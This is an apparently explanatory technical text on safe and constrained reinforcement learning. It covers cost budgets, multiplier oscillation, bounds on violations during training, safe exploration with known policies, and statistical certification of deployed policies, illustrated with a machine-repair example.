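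A robot that cannot meet a deadline can fall short by arriving late. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) corrects the robot's actions so that it visits certain regions within given time windows. If the robot starts too far away or its motors are too weak, a slack variable allows it to be late. The correction keeps the delay and the control effort small, and the paper proves an upper limit on the delay.

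*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also describes two ways to count the cost of failed runs in planning. In both, the planner first maximises the probability of success and then minimises cost. One ignores the cost of runs that never reach the goal, while the other counts their cost up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. For "cheap, then strong", the mean cost per episode is 2.32 by the first count and 2.8 by the second. The second suits an owner who also has to pay for failed repairs.

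### Raising the budget

With a budget of 6, making up to six cheap attempts meets the target. The mean cost is 2.38, compared with 2.8 for "cheap, then strong" under a budget of 4. Raising the hard limit therefore lowers the mean cost here, but the owner must accept that 13% of episodes cost more than 4 and some cost 6.

### Giving up

An agent can also decline to continue. In Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, an agent can run into dead ends, states from which it can no longer reach its goal. One version of the problem charges a finite penalty $D$ for failure. It would be natural to charge it only in dead ends, but this has an odd consequence. Suppose a state's only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is then

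$$\epsilon(D+1)+(1-\epsilon)D=D+\epsilon ,$$

so the state is worse than a dead end, even though success is still possible. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay $D$ and give up as soon as going on would cost at least as much.

In the repair problem, the penalty works like the payment for each success, so raising it beyond 65 changes nothing. Kolobov and colleagues prove more generally that, with a high enough penalty, the agent first maximises its chance of success and then minimises cost.

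Giving up on a task saves money, but it helps meet a success-rate target only if the target counts just the tasks the agent accepts. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard faults, an agent with a budget of 4 that accepts every task repairs 79% of machines. If it can recognise hard faults and refuses 87% of them, it repairs 95% of the machines it accepts, but only 54% of all machines.

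## Guarantees during training

An agent that learns on real machines spends money and leaves faults unrepaired while it learns. Its policy also changes between episodes, so a guarantee about training has to cover the whole sequence of policies.

### Adding up violations

Let $R_k$ and $J_k$ be the expected reward and expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$. Let $R^*$ be the expected reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and $d$ the limit on expected cost. Over $T$ episodes,

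$$\text{regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}(R^*-R_k),$$

$$\text{signed violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}(J_k-d),\qquad \text{positive-part violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max(0,\,J_k-d).$$

A typical theorem shows that such a total grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average per episode shrinks like 1/√T.

Suppose the limit is 4 and the expected cost alternates between 2 and 6 from one episode to the next. After 100 episodes, the signed violation is 0 because good and bad episodes cancel, while the positive-part violation is 50 × 2 = 100. After a million episodes, the signed violation is still 0, although half a million policies have broken the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this "error cancellations". Later papers call the signed violation "weak" and the positive-part violation "strong".

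*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* takes the maximum with zero after summing over episodes, not for each episode. Episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can therefore still cancel episodes that violate it, and the alternating policies have a violation of 0.

Regret can also cancel, because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than $R^*$. Strong duality limits this gain to the optimal multiplier times the violation. For example, in the repair problem with a target of 87.5%, four cheap attempts cost 0.299 units less than the optimal mixture, which is 65 times their shortfall of 0.0046. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove that both regret and violation grow at most as √T in tasks that never end.

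### Why multiplier methods oscillate

A multiplier accumulates past violations, so it reacts late. It rises while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit. By then the penalty is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots again.

A toy version shows the effect. Let $x$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and $y$ the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its correct value. With a step size of η, the updates are

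$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta x_k .$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_k^2+y_k^2)$, so the pair circles the solution at a slowly growing distance. With η = 0.1, one circuit takes about 63 updates. Over many circuits, the average of $x$ is small compared with its swings, but about half of the policies exceed the limit.

Multiplying both values by 1 − ητ at each update, before adding the other term, can also damp the oscillation. The squared distance then changes by a factor of (1 − ητ)² + η². With η = τ = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so the pair spirals inwards.

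Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, adding a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. In the repair problem, such a bonus makes the agent shift gradually from four cheap attempts to "cheap, then strong" as the multiplier rises, instead of switching abruptly at 65, so a fixed multiplier can select a mixture. However, the extra terms move the solution slightly away from the correct one, towards a random policy and a multiplier of zero. Making them smaller reduces this error but also weakens the damping.

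Müller and colleagues compared the two versions on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because oscillations do not appear when the constraint is too easy to satisfy. The standard method kept breaking the constraint throughout, even though its average error shrank. A larger step size made its oscillations faster but no smaller. With the extra terms, the oscillations died down. But the standard method scored better on signed totals, so a comparison using only those would have favoured the less safe algorithm.

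### From the average policy to the last one

A random draw from all the stored policies can satisfy the constraint, as in the repair problem, but the last policy may still violate it. If costs alternate between 2 and 6, the last policy's cost is 2 or 6, depending on when training stops. In the experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), oscillation caused a standard method's last policy to violate the constraint. A method that adjusts the multiplier like an industrial controller hardly oscillated, but its policy was far from optimal. The last policies of the paper's two methods came close to the optimum, a property called *last-iterate convergence*.

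Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of order √T for two families of algorithms. The first solves a linear program before each episode, using the estimates so far. Each policy then satisfies an optimistic version of the constraint, and any violation comes from estimation errors that shrink as data accumulate, which gives a bound on the positive-part violation. The second family uses multipliers, as most practical methods do, and takes less computation. No single step solves the constrained problem, and the proof bounds only the signed total of violations. They left open whether stronger bounds hold for multiplier methods.

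Müller and colleagues gave the first positive-part bound for an efficient multiplier method. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) improved the rate to √T but gave no guarantee for the last policy. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) kept the total violation nearly constant and added a guarantee for the last policy, but with more regret.

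| Multiplier method | Regret | Violation | Violation total | Violation bound for a million episodes, without constants | Covers the last policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | √T | √T | signed | 1,000 | no |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | positive-part | 380,000 | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √T | √T | positive-part | 1,000 | no |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | T^(5/6) | nearly constant | positive-part | does not grow, apart from logarithms | yes |

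A positive-part bound also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total violation is at most $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. With a total of 1,000 over a million episodes, at most 10,000 episodes, or 1%, can exceed it by 0.1 or more. With a total of 380,000, the bound is 3.8 million episodes, which is uninformative because only a million were run. The rate $T^{0.93}$ is also very slow, since halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at $\sqrt{T}$. Müller and colleagues found that their algorithm, with settings chosen by experiment, did much better in simulation than this bound suggests.

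Zuo and colleagues tighten the constraint by a safety margin that shrinks over time. They prove that the errors in episode $k$ shrink at least as fast as $k^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. The margin shrinks at the same rate but starts larger, so from some episode onwards it covers the errors and no further violations occur. The margin also lowers the reward in each episode, and margins of order $k^{-1/6}$ add up to order $T^{5/6}$, which explains the regret.

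The "constant" can be enormous, though, because the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows with the ninth power of the number of steps $H$. Zuo and colleagues used $H=5$ in their experiments, and $5^9$ is already about two million, before any other factors. They also scaled the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical margin was too conservative. Violations stayed near zero, which is good evidence for the algorithm but does not test the margin in the theorem. The method also needs a lower bound on the slack, because its cap on the multiplier depends on that bound.

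### What deep-learning methods do while they train

Results for neural networks usually describe the policy at the end of training. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) also recorded how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. They compared their method, SDLA, with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, on simulated robots that must walk without breaking a speed limit too often. The cost limit was 25.

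| Task | Method | Policy updates with cost over the limit | Overshoot, averaged over all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant | SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 |

The last column is the positive-part violation per update. In a separate set of runs, PPO-Lagrangian finished with mean costs of 22.5 on Ant and 13.5 on Walker2d, both within the limit. Those final figures don't show that the method spends about 40% of its training over the limit.

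SDLA recomputes the multiplier from each new batch of episodes. It adds the ordinary average cost to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after subtracting the penalty. It starts to penalise cost when the sum exceeds the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start at half the limit, or 12.5. An early penalty alone could explain the improvement, so Yu and colleagues tested a variant that always starts penalising at half the limit. On Ant, the variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, less often than PPO-Lagrangian but much more often than SDLA.

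On Walker2d, SDLA exceeds the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian, but by nearly as much when it does. Dividing the average overshoot by the share of updates over the limit gives roughly 11 for SDLA and 12 for PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA also changed its multiplier about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian did, so a steady multiplier does not indicate a steady cost.

Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a set of first-person video-game tasks with 18 combinations of task and difficulty. SDLA's mean cost at the end of training was within the limit in all 18. A version of Sauté RL, which includes the remaining budget in the policy's input, was over the limit in 11, although it met the limit on all five robot tasks. These figures don't show how many individual episodes went over the limit.

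### Three levels of safety for a learner

The theoretical results differ in what the learner must know before it starts. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) sets out three scenarios. In all three, the objective may change arbitrarily from episode to episode, while the costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Let ζ be the slack of the safest policy and $\zeta_0$ the slack of a policy that the learner already knows, where $\zeta_0$ may be much smaller than ζ. The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size.

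| What the learner must know | Positive-part violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| That a feasible policy exists | √T | √T |
| A policy with slack, and its expected costs | none, with high probability | √T / ζ₀², for ζ₀ below 1 |
| That a policy with slack exists | 1/ζ⁴, however long training lasts | √T / ζ² + 1/ζ⁴, for ζ below 1 |

In the first scenario, the learner chooses from the set of policies that might satisfy the constraints, given its data so far. This set always contains the safe policies and shrinks towards them. The third scenario starts with a search phase, in which one algorithm looks for a policy with low violation while another finds the constraint that this policy violates most. Once they have found a policy that satisfies every constraint with clear slack, the learner continues as in the second scenario, so all the violations occur during the search.

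Stradi and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the slack ζ is unavoidable. Any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T has regret of at least order √T/ζ on some problems.

### Why the first episode needs a known safe policy

Before the first episode the learner has no data, so as far as it knows, any policy might exceed the limit. It can be sure of satisfying the constraint from the start only if it begins with a policy known to be safe. That policy must also stay strictly below the limit, because otherwise the learner could never try anything else without risking a violation.

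The algorithm for the second scenario, S-OPS, shows how slack pays for exploration. Suppose the known policy has an expected cost of β, and the data so far allow a new policy to cost up to $w$ on average, where $w$ is above the limit $d$. At the start of each episode, S-OPS chooses the known policy with probability

$$q=\frac{w-d}{w-\beta}$$

and otherwise runs the new policy for the whole episode. The expected cost is then at most $q\beta+(1-q)w=d$. With a limit of 4 and a new policy that might cost up to 8, the result depends on the known policy as follows:

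| Expected cost of the known policy | Slack | Share of episodes for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

$w$ falls as data accumulate. If the known policy has a cost of 2 and $w$ has fallen to 5, the new policy runs in two thirds of the episodes. Once $w$ reaches 4, the new policy runs in all of them.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, found that S-OPS is better than its original analysis suggested. Rearranging the formula for $q$ gives

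$$q=\frac{(1-q)(w-d)}{\zeta_0},\qquad \zeta_0=d-\beta .$$

The factor 1 − $q$ is the probability that the new policy runs and the learner gets data about it. These data reduce $w-d$. Zuo and Stradi show that the sum of $(1-q)(w-d)$ over all episodes is at most of order √T. The learner therefore uses the known policy in at most about √T/ζ₀ episodes, and the regret has the same order, with ζ₀ in place of the earlier bound's ζ₀².

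Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the known policy to search safely for one with more slack. After about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes, it has a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, and it uses that policy as the safe policy from then on. The regret is of order √T/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ). Ignoring constants, with a million episodes, ζ₀ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.5, the original bound for S-OPS is ten million, the improved bound is 100,000, and the MA-OPS bound is 2,200. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, ζ₀ and ζ by more than logarithmic factors.

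These algorithms keep a table of all states, which is impossible if there are too many. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for *linear* CMDPs, in which a limited number of features describes how the environment behaves. The best earlier algorithm for this setting allowed violations of order √T, and its computing time grew as $T^H$. The new algorithm has no violations, with high probability, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states.

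Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm also needs a known safe policy with slack but uses it differently. It runs the safe policy when it is still too uncertain about that policy's results. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that satisfy the constraint under a pessimistic estimate. Once the algorithm knows the safe policy well, it can mix in a little of another policy and still satisfy the constraint under that estimate, so it always has something new to try. In a simplified one-step version of the problem, they prove that the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

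The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{m^5H^8T}/\zeta_0$ for $m$ features, $H$ steps per episode, $T$ episodes and a slack of $\zeta_0$. With ten features, ten steps and a slack of 1, it falls below the largest possible loss only after about 100 billion episodes. The result shows that safe learning is possible in this setting with a reasonable amount of computation, but the bound gives little indication of how fast an agent would learn in practice.

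### What "zero violation" covers

In most of these theorems, "zero violation" means that the expected cost of each episode's policy is within the limit. The repair agent that makes low-cost attempts until one works therefore has zero violation under a limit of 4, although about 13% of its episodes exceed it.

For S-OPS, the expectation also covers the random choice between two policies. If the limit is 4, the known policy has an expected cost of 2, and the new policy has a true expected cost of 8, running the new policy in a third of the episodes gives an overall expected cost of exactly 4. In those episodes, however, the agent runs a policy whose own expected cost is twice the limit.

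Kitamura and colleagues argue that limiting each step separately can be too strict, because a drone can briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery does not run out. Their constraint limits the drone's expected total energy use, so it does not rule out an empty battery on a single flight.

The guarantees also hold only with high probability, usually written 1 − δ. This probability covers the whole of training, so in a fraction δ of runs, any number of episodes may have violations. The guarantees depend on accurate inputs as well. If the known policy has an average cost of 3 but the learner is given a value of 2, S-OPS can reach an expected cost of (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 8 = 4.67.

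In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, "zero violation" means strict feasibility, which applies only to the policy the algorithm returns at the end of training.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves a stronger guarantee, in which the constraint applies to every step the agent actually takes rather than to an average over random outcomes. However, the learner must know more at the start. It needs a set of states and actions within which it can complete an episode safely, together with their safety values. It also needs a list of the states that can follow each action, though not their probabilities. If the list omits a dangerous state, the agent will eventually enter it, and if it includes a dangerous state that can't occur, the agent may never try the best action. The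 minimal safe budgets described earlier require the same kind of list.

### A budget from the first episode, a target only later

A mask with correct prices keeps even an untrained agent within its budget from the first episode. This guarantee has no failure probability δ, and it applies to the money actually spent.

A mask can enforce a hard budget throughout training, but it can't enforce a performance target. With a hard budget of 4, an untrained repair agent that picks uniformly at random from giving up and the attempts that fit within its remaining budget repairs only about 50% of faults. It has to learn before it can reach a feasible target such as 87.5%. The knowledge needed for safe learning is also much harder to get for a target than for a budget. The known safe policy for a budget can be to do nothing, which leaves the largest possible slack, but doing nothing gives the lowest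 possible success rate.

A safe policy for a performance target already beats that target. Suppose the owner has a budget of 5, a target of 90%, and a known policy that repairs 92.8% of faults. An untested policy might repair none, so the agent may use it with probability $p$ only if 0.928 × (1 − $p$) is at least 0.9. This allows the new policy in at most about 3% of episodes. The method suits an owner who has a good agent and wants one that uses less of the budget, but it can't produce the first good agent.

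Without a known policy, the owner has to accept some shortfall during training, as in the first and third scenarios of Stradi and colleagues. In the third, the total shortfall is guaranteed to stop growing only if the target leaves enough slack. With a budget of 4 and a target of 87.5%, the slack ζ is 0.005, so 1/ζ⁴ is 1.6 billion.

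## Guarantees after deployment

After training, the owner usually freezes the policy and deploys it. A mask or cut-off still enforces a hard budget as long as its meter is accurate and its cost bounds are correct. Harder faults don't affect this guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the success probabilities, but higher costs can break it. For example, if the cost of a strong attempt rises from 3 to 3.5 units and the mask still assumes 3, an agent with a budget of 4 can make a cheap attempt and then a strong one, spending 4.5.

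Whether a policy meets a constraint on an average also depends on which tasks arrive and how the environment responds, and either can change while the policy stays the same.

### When the mix of tasks changes

In the earlier example with easy and hard faults, an agent that makes up to four one-unit attempts repairs 99.8% of easy faults and 59% of hard ones. The table shows what happens as the share of hard faults rises.

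| Share of hard faults | Success rate | Mean cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.4% | 2.10 | 4 |
| 60% | 75.4% | 2.27 | 4 |
| 70% | 71.3% | 2.44 | 4 |
| 80% | 67.2% | 2.61 | 4 |

With equal shares, the agent meets a success target of 75% and a limit of 2.5 on the mean cost. It misses the target once more than 61% of faults are hard and exceeds the cost limit once more than 73% are, but it stays within the hard budget in every row.

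If only the mix has changed, the success rate in each group is the same as before, so an operator who can tell the two groups apart can recompute the average from the old test results and the new shares. That doesn't work if the environment itself has changed. For example, if worn tools lower the success probability on hard faults from 0.2 to 0.15, the agent repairs 48% of them, and the operator can learn this only from new tests.

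### What a test can establish

If a policy breaks its limit with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is 4.9%. A test of 300 episodes without a violation therefore rules out violation rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes. Ruling out violations altogether requires an argument about the mechanism, like the one for the mask.

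Such a statement includes two probabilities. One bounds the violation rate, and the other bounds the chance that an unrepresentative sample has made the first bound wrong. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which covers learned safety controllers for robots, describes tests of the same form.

For a success rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

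where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $p$ the true one. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and ε to 0.02 gives $n=\ln 40/(2\times0.02^2)$, or about 4,600 episodes. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, which makes it cautious. For a success rate near 90%, the usual normal approximation suggests that about 860 episodes are enough. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, avoids both the approximation and most of the excess caution.

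These calculations assume that each episode has a freshly drawn task. Suppose a policy always exceeds its budget on one task in ten, and a tester runs three tasks 100 times each. With probability 0.9³, or 73%, none of the three is a task on which the policy exceeds its budget, and the tester sees 300 episodes without a violation although the true violation rate is 10%.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use repeated runs to assess on what share of new tasks a policy performs well on average. They run a frozen policy many times on each sampled task, compute a lower confidence bound on its average performance, and count the tasks whose bound reaches a chosen threshold. From this count, after allowing for a few wrong bounds, they calculate a minimum share of new tasks on which average performance reaches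 the threshold. For example, if all 250 sampled tasks pass and each task's bound is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, the formula certifies a share of about 94% with 99% overall confidence. In tests on grid-world navigation, simulated robots and tasks specified by logical formulas, the certified shares were close to the shares measured with ten million runs per environment, and never above them.

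### Choosing a policy with its own test results

Suppose an owner has 20 candidate policies, all with a true violation rate just above 1%. The owner tests each for 300 episodes and releases one that had no violations. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The claim "below 1% with 95% confidence" is then wrong far more than 5% of the time. Retraining and retesting a policy until it passes has the same effect.

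The simplest remedy is to choose a policy with one set of results and test only the winner on 300 new episodes. The owner can instead divide the 5% error equally among the 20 candidates, so that each has to pass at an error level of 0.25%. This takes about 600 episodes per candidate, or 12,000 in all.

### Certifying a policy before release

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed making such a guarantee a requirement on the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

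$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. The user chooses $g$ and δ. A common design is to train a candidate policy on one part of the data and compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ from the rest. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

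Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets insulin doses before meals. They defined $g$ as the increase in hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) compared with the current treatment. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that increased hypoglycaemia, and three to six months of data were enough to find improvements. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward penalised it.

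The guarantee limits the probability that the algorithm releases an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidates are unsafe, and the test passes 5% of unsafe candidates and 80% of safe ones. On average, it releases 4.95 unsafe policies and 0.8 safe ones per 100 candidates. This meets a 5% limit on unsafe releases, but 86% of the released policies are unsafe. So when a procedure rarely certifies a policy, there is some reason to doubt that the policies it does certify are safe.

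Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They first train a cost model on human comparisons of answers to score how harmful an answer is. The language model then learns to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a safety margin, below a limit. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test, which uses held-out prompts and a bound based on Student's t-distribution. That bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples.

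In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This is weak evidence for the guarantee. Even if the trials were fully independent, zero failures would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Every candidate was safe and passed the test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

An average harm score can hide bad answers behind very safe ones, as Peng and colleagues found. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, certify the probability that an episode exceeds its budget. For small problems, they sample each action in each state many times and form a set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ of transition probabilities that are compatible with the results. They then compute the highest overrun probability that these sets allow, working backwards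 from the end of the episode:

$$\bar q_t(s,b)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{t+1}(s',\,b-c),$$

where $a$ is the policy's action, $c$ is its cost, and $\bar q$ equals 1 once the remaining budget $b$ is negative. Rounding costs up and the budget down keeps the result on the safe side.

The agent that makes cheap attempts until one works spends more than 4 if its first four attempts fail. If the data only show that each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.35 and 0.45, the certified probability of spending more than 4 is based on the lower end of that range, which gives 0.65⁴, or 17.9%. If the success probability is actually 0.4, the true value is 13%. The agent would pass with a tolerance of 20% but not with 15%.

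This approach also solves the selection problem. The confidence sets describe the environment rather than any particular policy, so if they are correct, the bounds hold for all policies at once, including one that the learner picks after seeing the data. The approach requires a finite table of states, a simulator, known costs, a known limit on how many states can follow an action, and a solver for the resulting planning problem.

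Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of too much line overload had to stay below 15%. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. A baseline that limited the mean overload, tightly enough that Markov's inequality implied the same 15% bound, returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples.

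For larger problems, Lu and Yi train a policy by trial and error and test it on new episodes. With one constraint, the test uses $2\ln(2/\zeta)/\rho^2$ episodes, where ζ is the allowed error probability and ρ is a safety margin. For ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, that is about 18,400 episodes. If the tolerance is 10%, the policy passes when its measured overrun rate is at most 9%. If the rate is higher, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED".

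In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify training data instead of a policy. They use a learned score to select recorded episodes that look safe, then train a policy to imitate them. Using labels for 200 randomly chosen episodes, they certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget, with an error probability of 10%. The procedure issued certificates for four of 15 tasks, though the trained policies had a mean cost within budget on 12. A policy trained on safe data can still exceed the budget. On a simulated swimming task with a budget of 20, policies that imitated only episodes within budget had a mean cost of 37.

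| Work | What the certificate covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues (insulin) | Average hypoglycaemia is no higher than under the current treatment | How often it occurs on a given day |
| Chittepu and colleagues | The average harm score is within its limit | Single answers, and errors in the cost model |
| Lu and Yi | The probability of going over budget is within the tolerance | How far an episode goes over |
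| Haroon and Fleming | The share of over-budget episodes in the training data is limited | The behaviour of the trained policy |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | A minimum share of new tasks reaches the required average | Single episodes, and how bad the other tasks are |

None of these certificates covers a change in the tasks or the environment. Chittepu and colleagues give the example of users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to reality for future work.

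### Constraints that hold in a range of environments

An owner who expects changes can require the constraint to hold in every environment within some range. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because real flight differs from the simulation. A *robust CMDP* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for instance those consistent with past data. The problem becomes

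$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{P\in\mathcal P}U(\pi,P)\ge b ,$$

where $R$ is the expected reward and $U$ the expected utility that must reach $b$.

In the example with easy and hard faults, suppose the owner expects the share of hard ones to stay between 40% and 80%. In the worst case, 80%, reaching a 75% success rate with only one-unit attempts requires a budget of 6, which gives a rate of 79%. A budget of 4 was enough for equal shares. If the share of hard faults later rises to 95%, the guarantee no longer applies.

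Strong duality can fail under such uncertainty, which makes robust CMDPs harder to solve with multipliers. The reward and the constraint each have their own worst case, and both worst cases can change with the policy. An example with the same two-state structure as the one in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* shows the effect.

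An agent earns 1 for each step at its base and must spend at least 10% of its time at an outpost. At the base it can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability $u$ between 0.25 and 1. From the outpost it always returns after one step. Suppose it tries to leave with probability $x$ at each step at the base. The worst case for the reward is $u=1$, where the agent spends a share $1/(1+x)$ of its time at the base. The worst case for the constraint is $u=0.25$, where it spends a share $0.25x/(1+0.25x)$ of its time at the outpost. The last column is the reward plus 2.5 times the margin on the constraint.

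| $x$ | Worst-case time at base | Worst-case time at outpost | Lagrangian at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The best policy that meets the constraint has $x=0.44$ and earns 0.69. The dual value is 0.75, because a lower multiplier makes $x=0$ more attractive and a higher one makes $x=1$ more attractive. No multiplier makes $x=0.44$ one of the best choices. This is worse than in the repair problem, where the optimal mixture tied for best at λ = 65.

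The agent could reach 0.75 on average by tossing a coin at the start to choose between never leaving and always trying to leave. If $u$ is known, a single value of $x$ has the same average effect as the coin toss, and strong duality holds. But that value is $1/(2+u)$, or 0.33 for $u=1$ and 0.44 for $u=0.25$, so no single $x$ works for every $u$. The gap therefore depends on which policies the agent may use. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) mentions studies that recover strong duality for restricted classes of policies.

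According to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), the standard step-by-step calculation for robust problems can't find the best policy even for a fixed multiplier. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives a case in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint conflict, and strong duality would not remove this problem. Wang and colleagues still use a multiplier, and they prove that their method converges to a policy that meets the constraint throughout the uncertainty set. They don't prove that this policy is the best one.

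### A multiplier that keeps updating

An agent can respond to its own results instead of preparing for every environment in advance. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does this by continuing to update the multiplier λ after training. Training covers many values of λ, so the policy learns a response to each. In deployment, λ starts at zero, and the agent applies the usual multiplier update, using its average result $\bar r_k$ over a short period $k$ as the measured success rate.

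Each update raises λ by at least η times the shortfall (a surplus counts as a negative shortfall). Adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\tau-\bar r_k)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta K},$$

so as long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall goes to zero. This holds along a single run, which is more useful to someone with one machine than an average over many hypothetical runs. It can take a long time, though. With η = 0.01 and a multiplier of 2, the bound on the average shortfall is 0.2 after 1,000 updates and 0.001 after 200,000. A larger η speeds this up at the price of a larger possible loss of reward.

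Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove their guarantee for a fixed environment, but the multiplier update uses actual results, so it can also respond to a change. Suppose the repair agent has a hard budget of 4 and a target of 80%. Four cheap attempts repair 87% of faults, so the multiplier settles near 2.5, where the agent sometimes gives up at once. Then the success probability of a cheap attempt drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and four cheap attempts repair only 76% of faults. A frozen policy would now repair at most 76%. If the multiplier keeps updating, it rises to 65, where the agent starts using "cheap, then strong", which still repairs 86%. Using it in 40% of episodes brings the average back to 80%.

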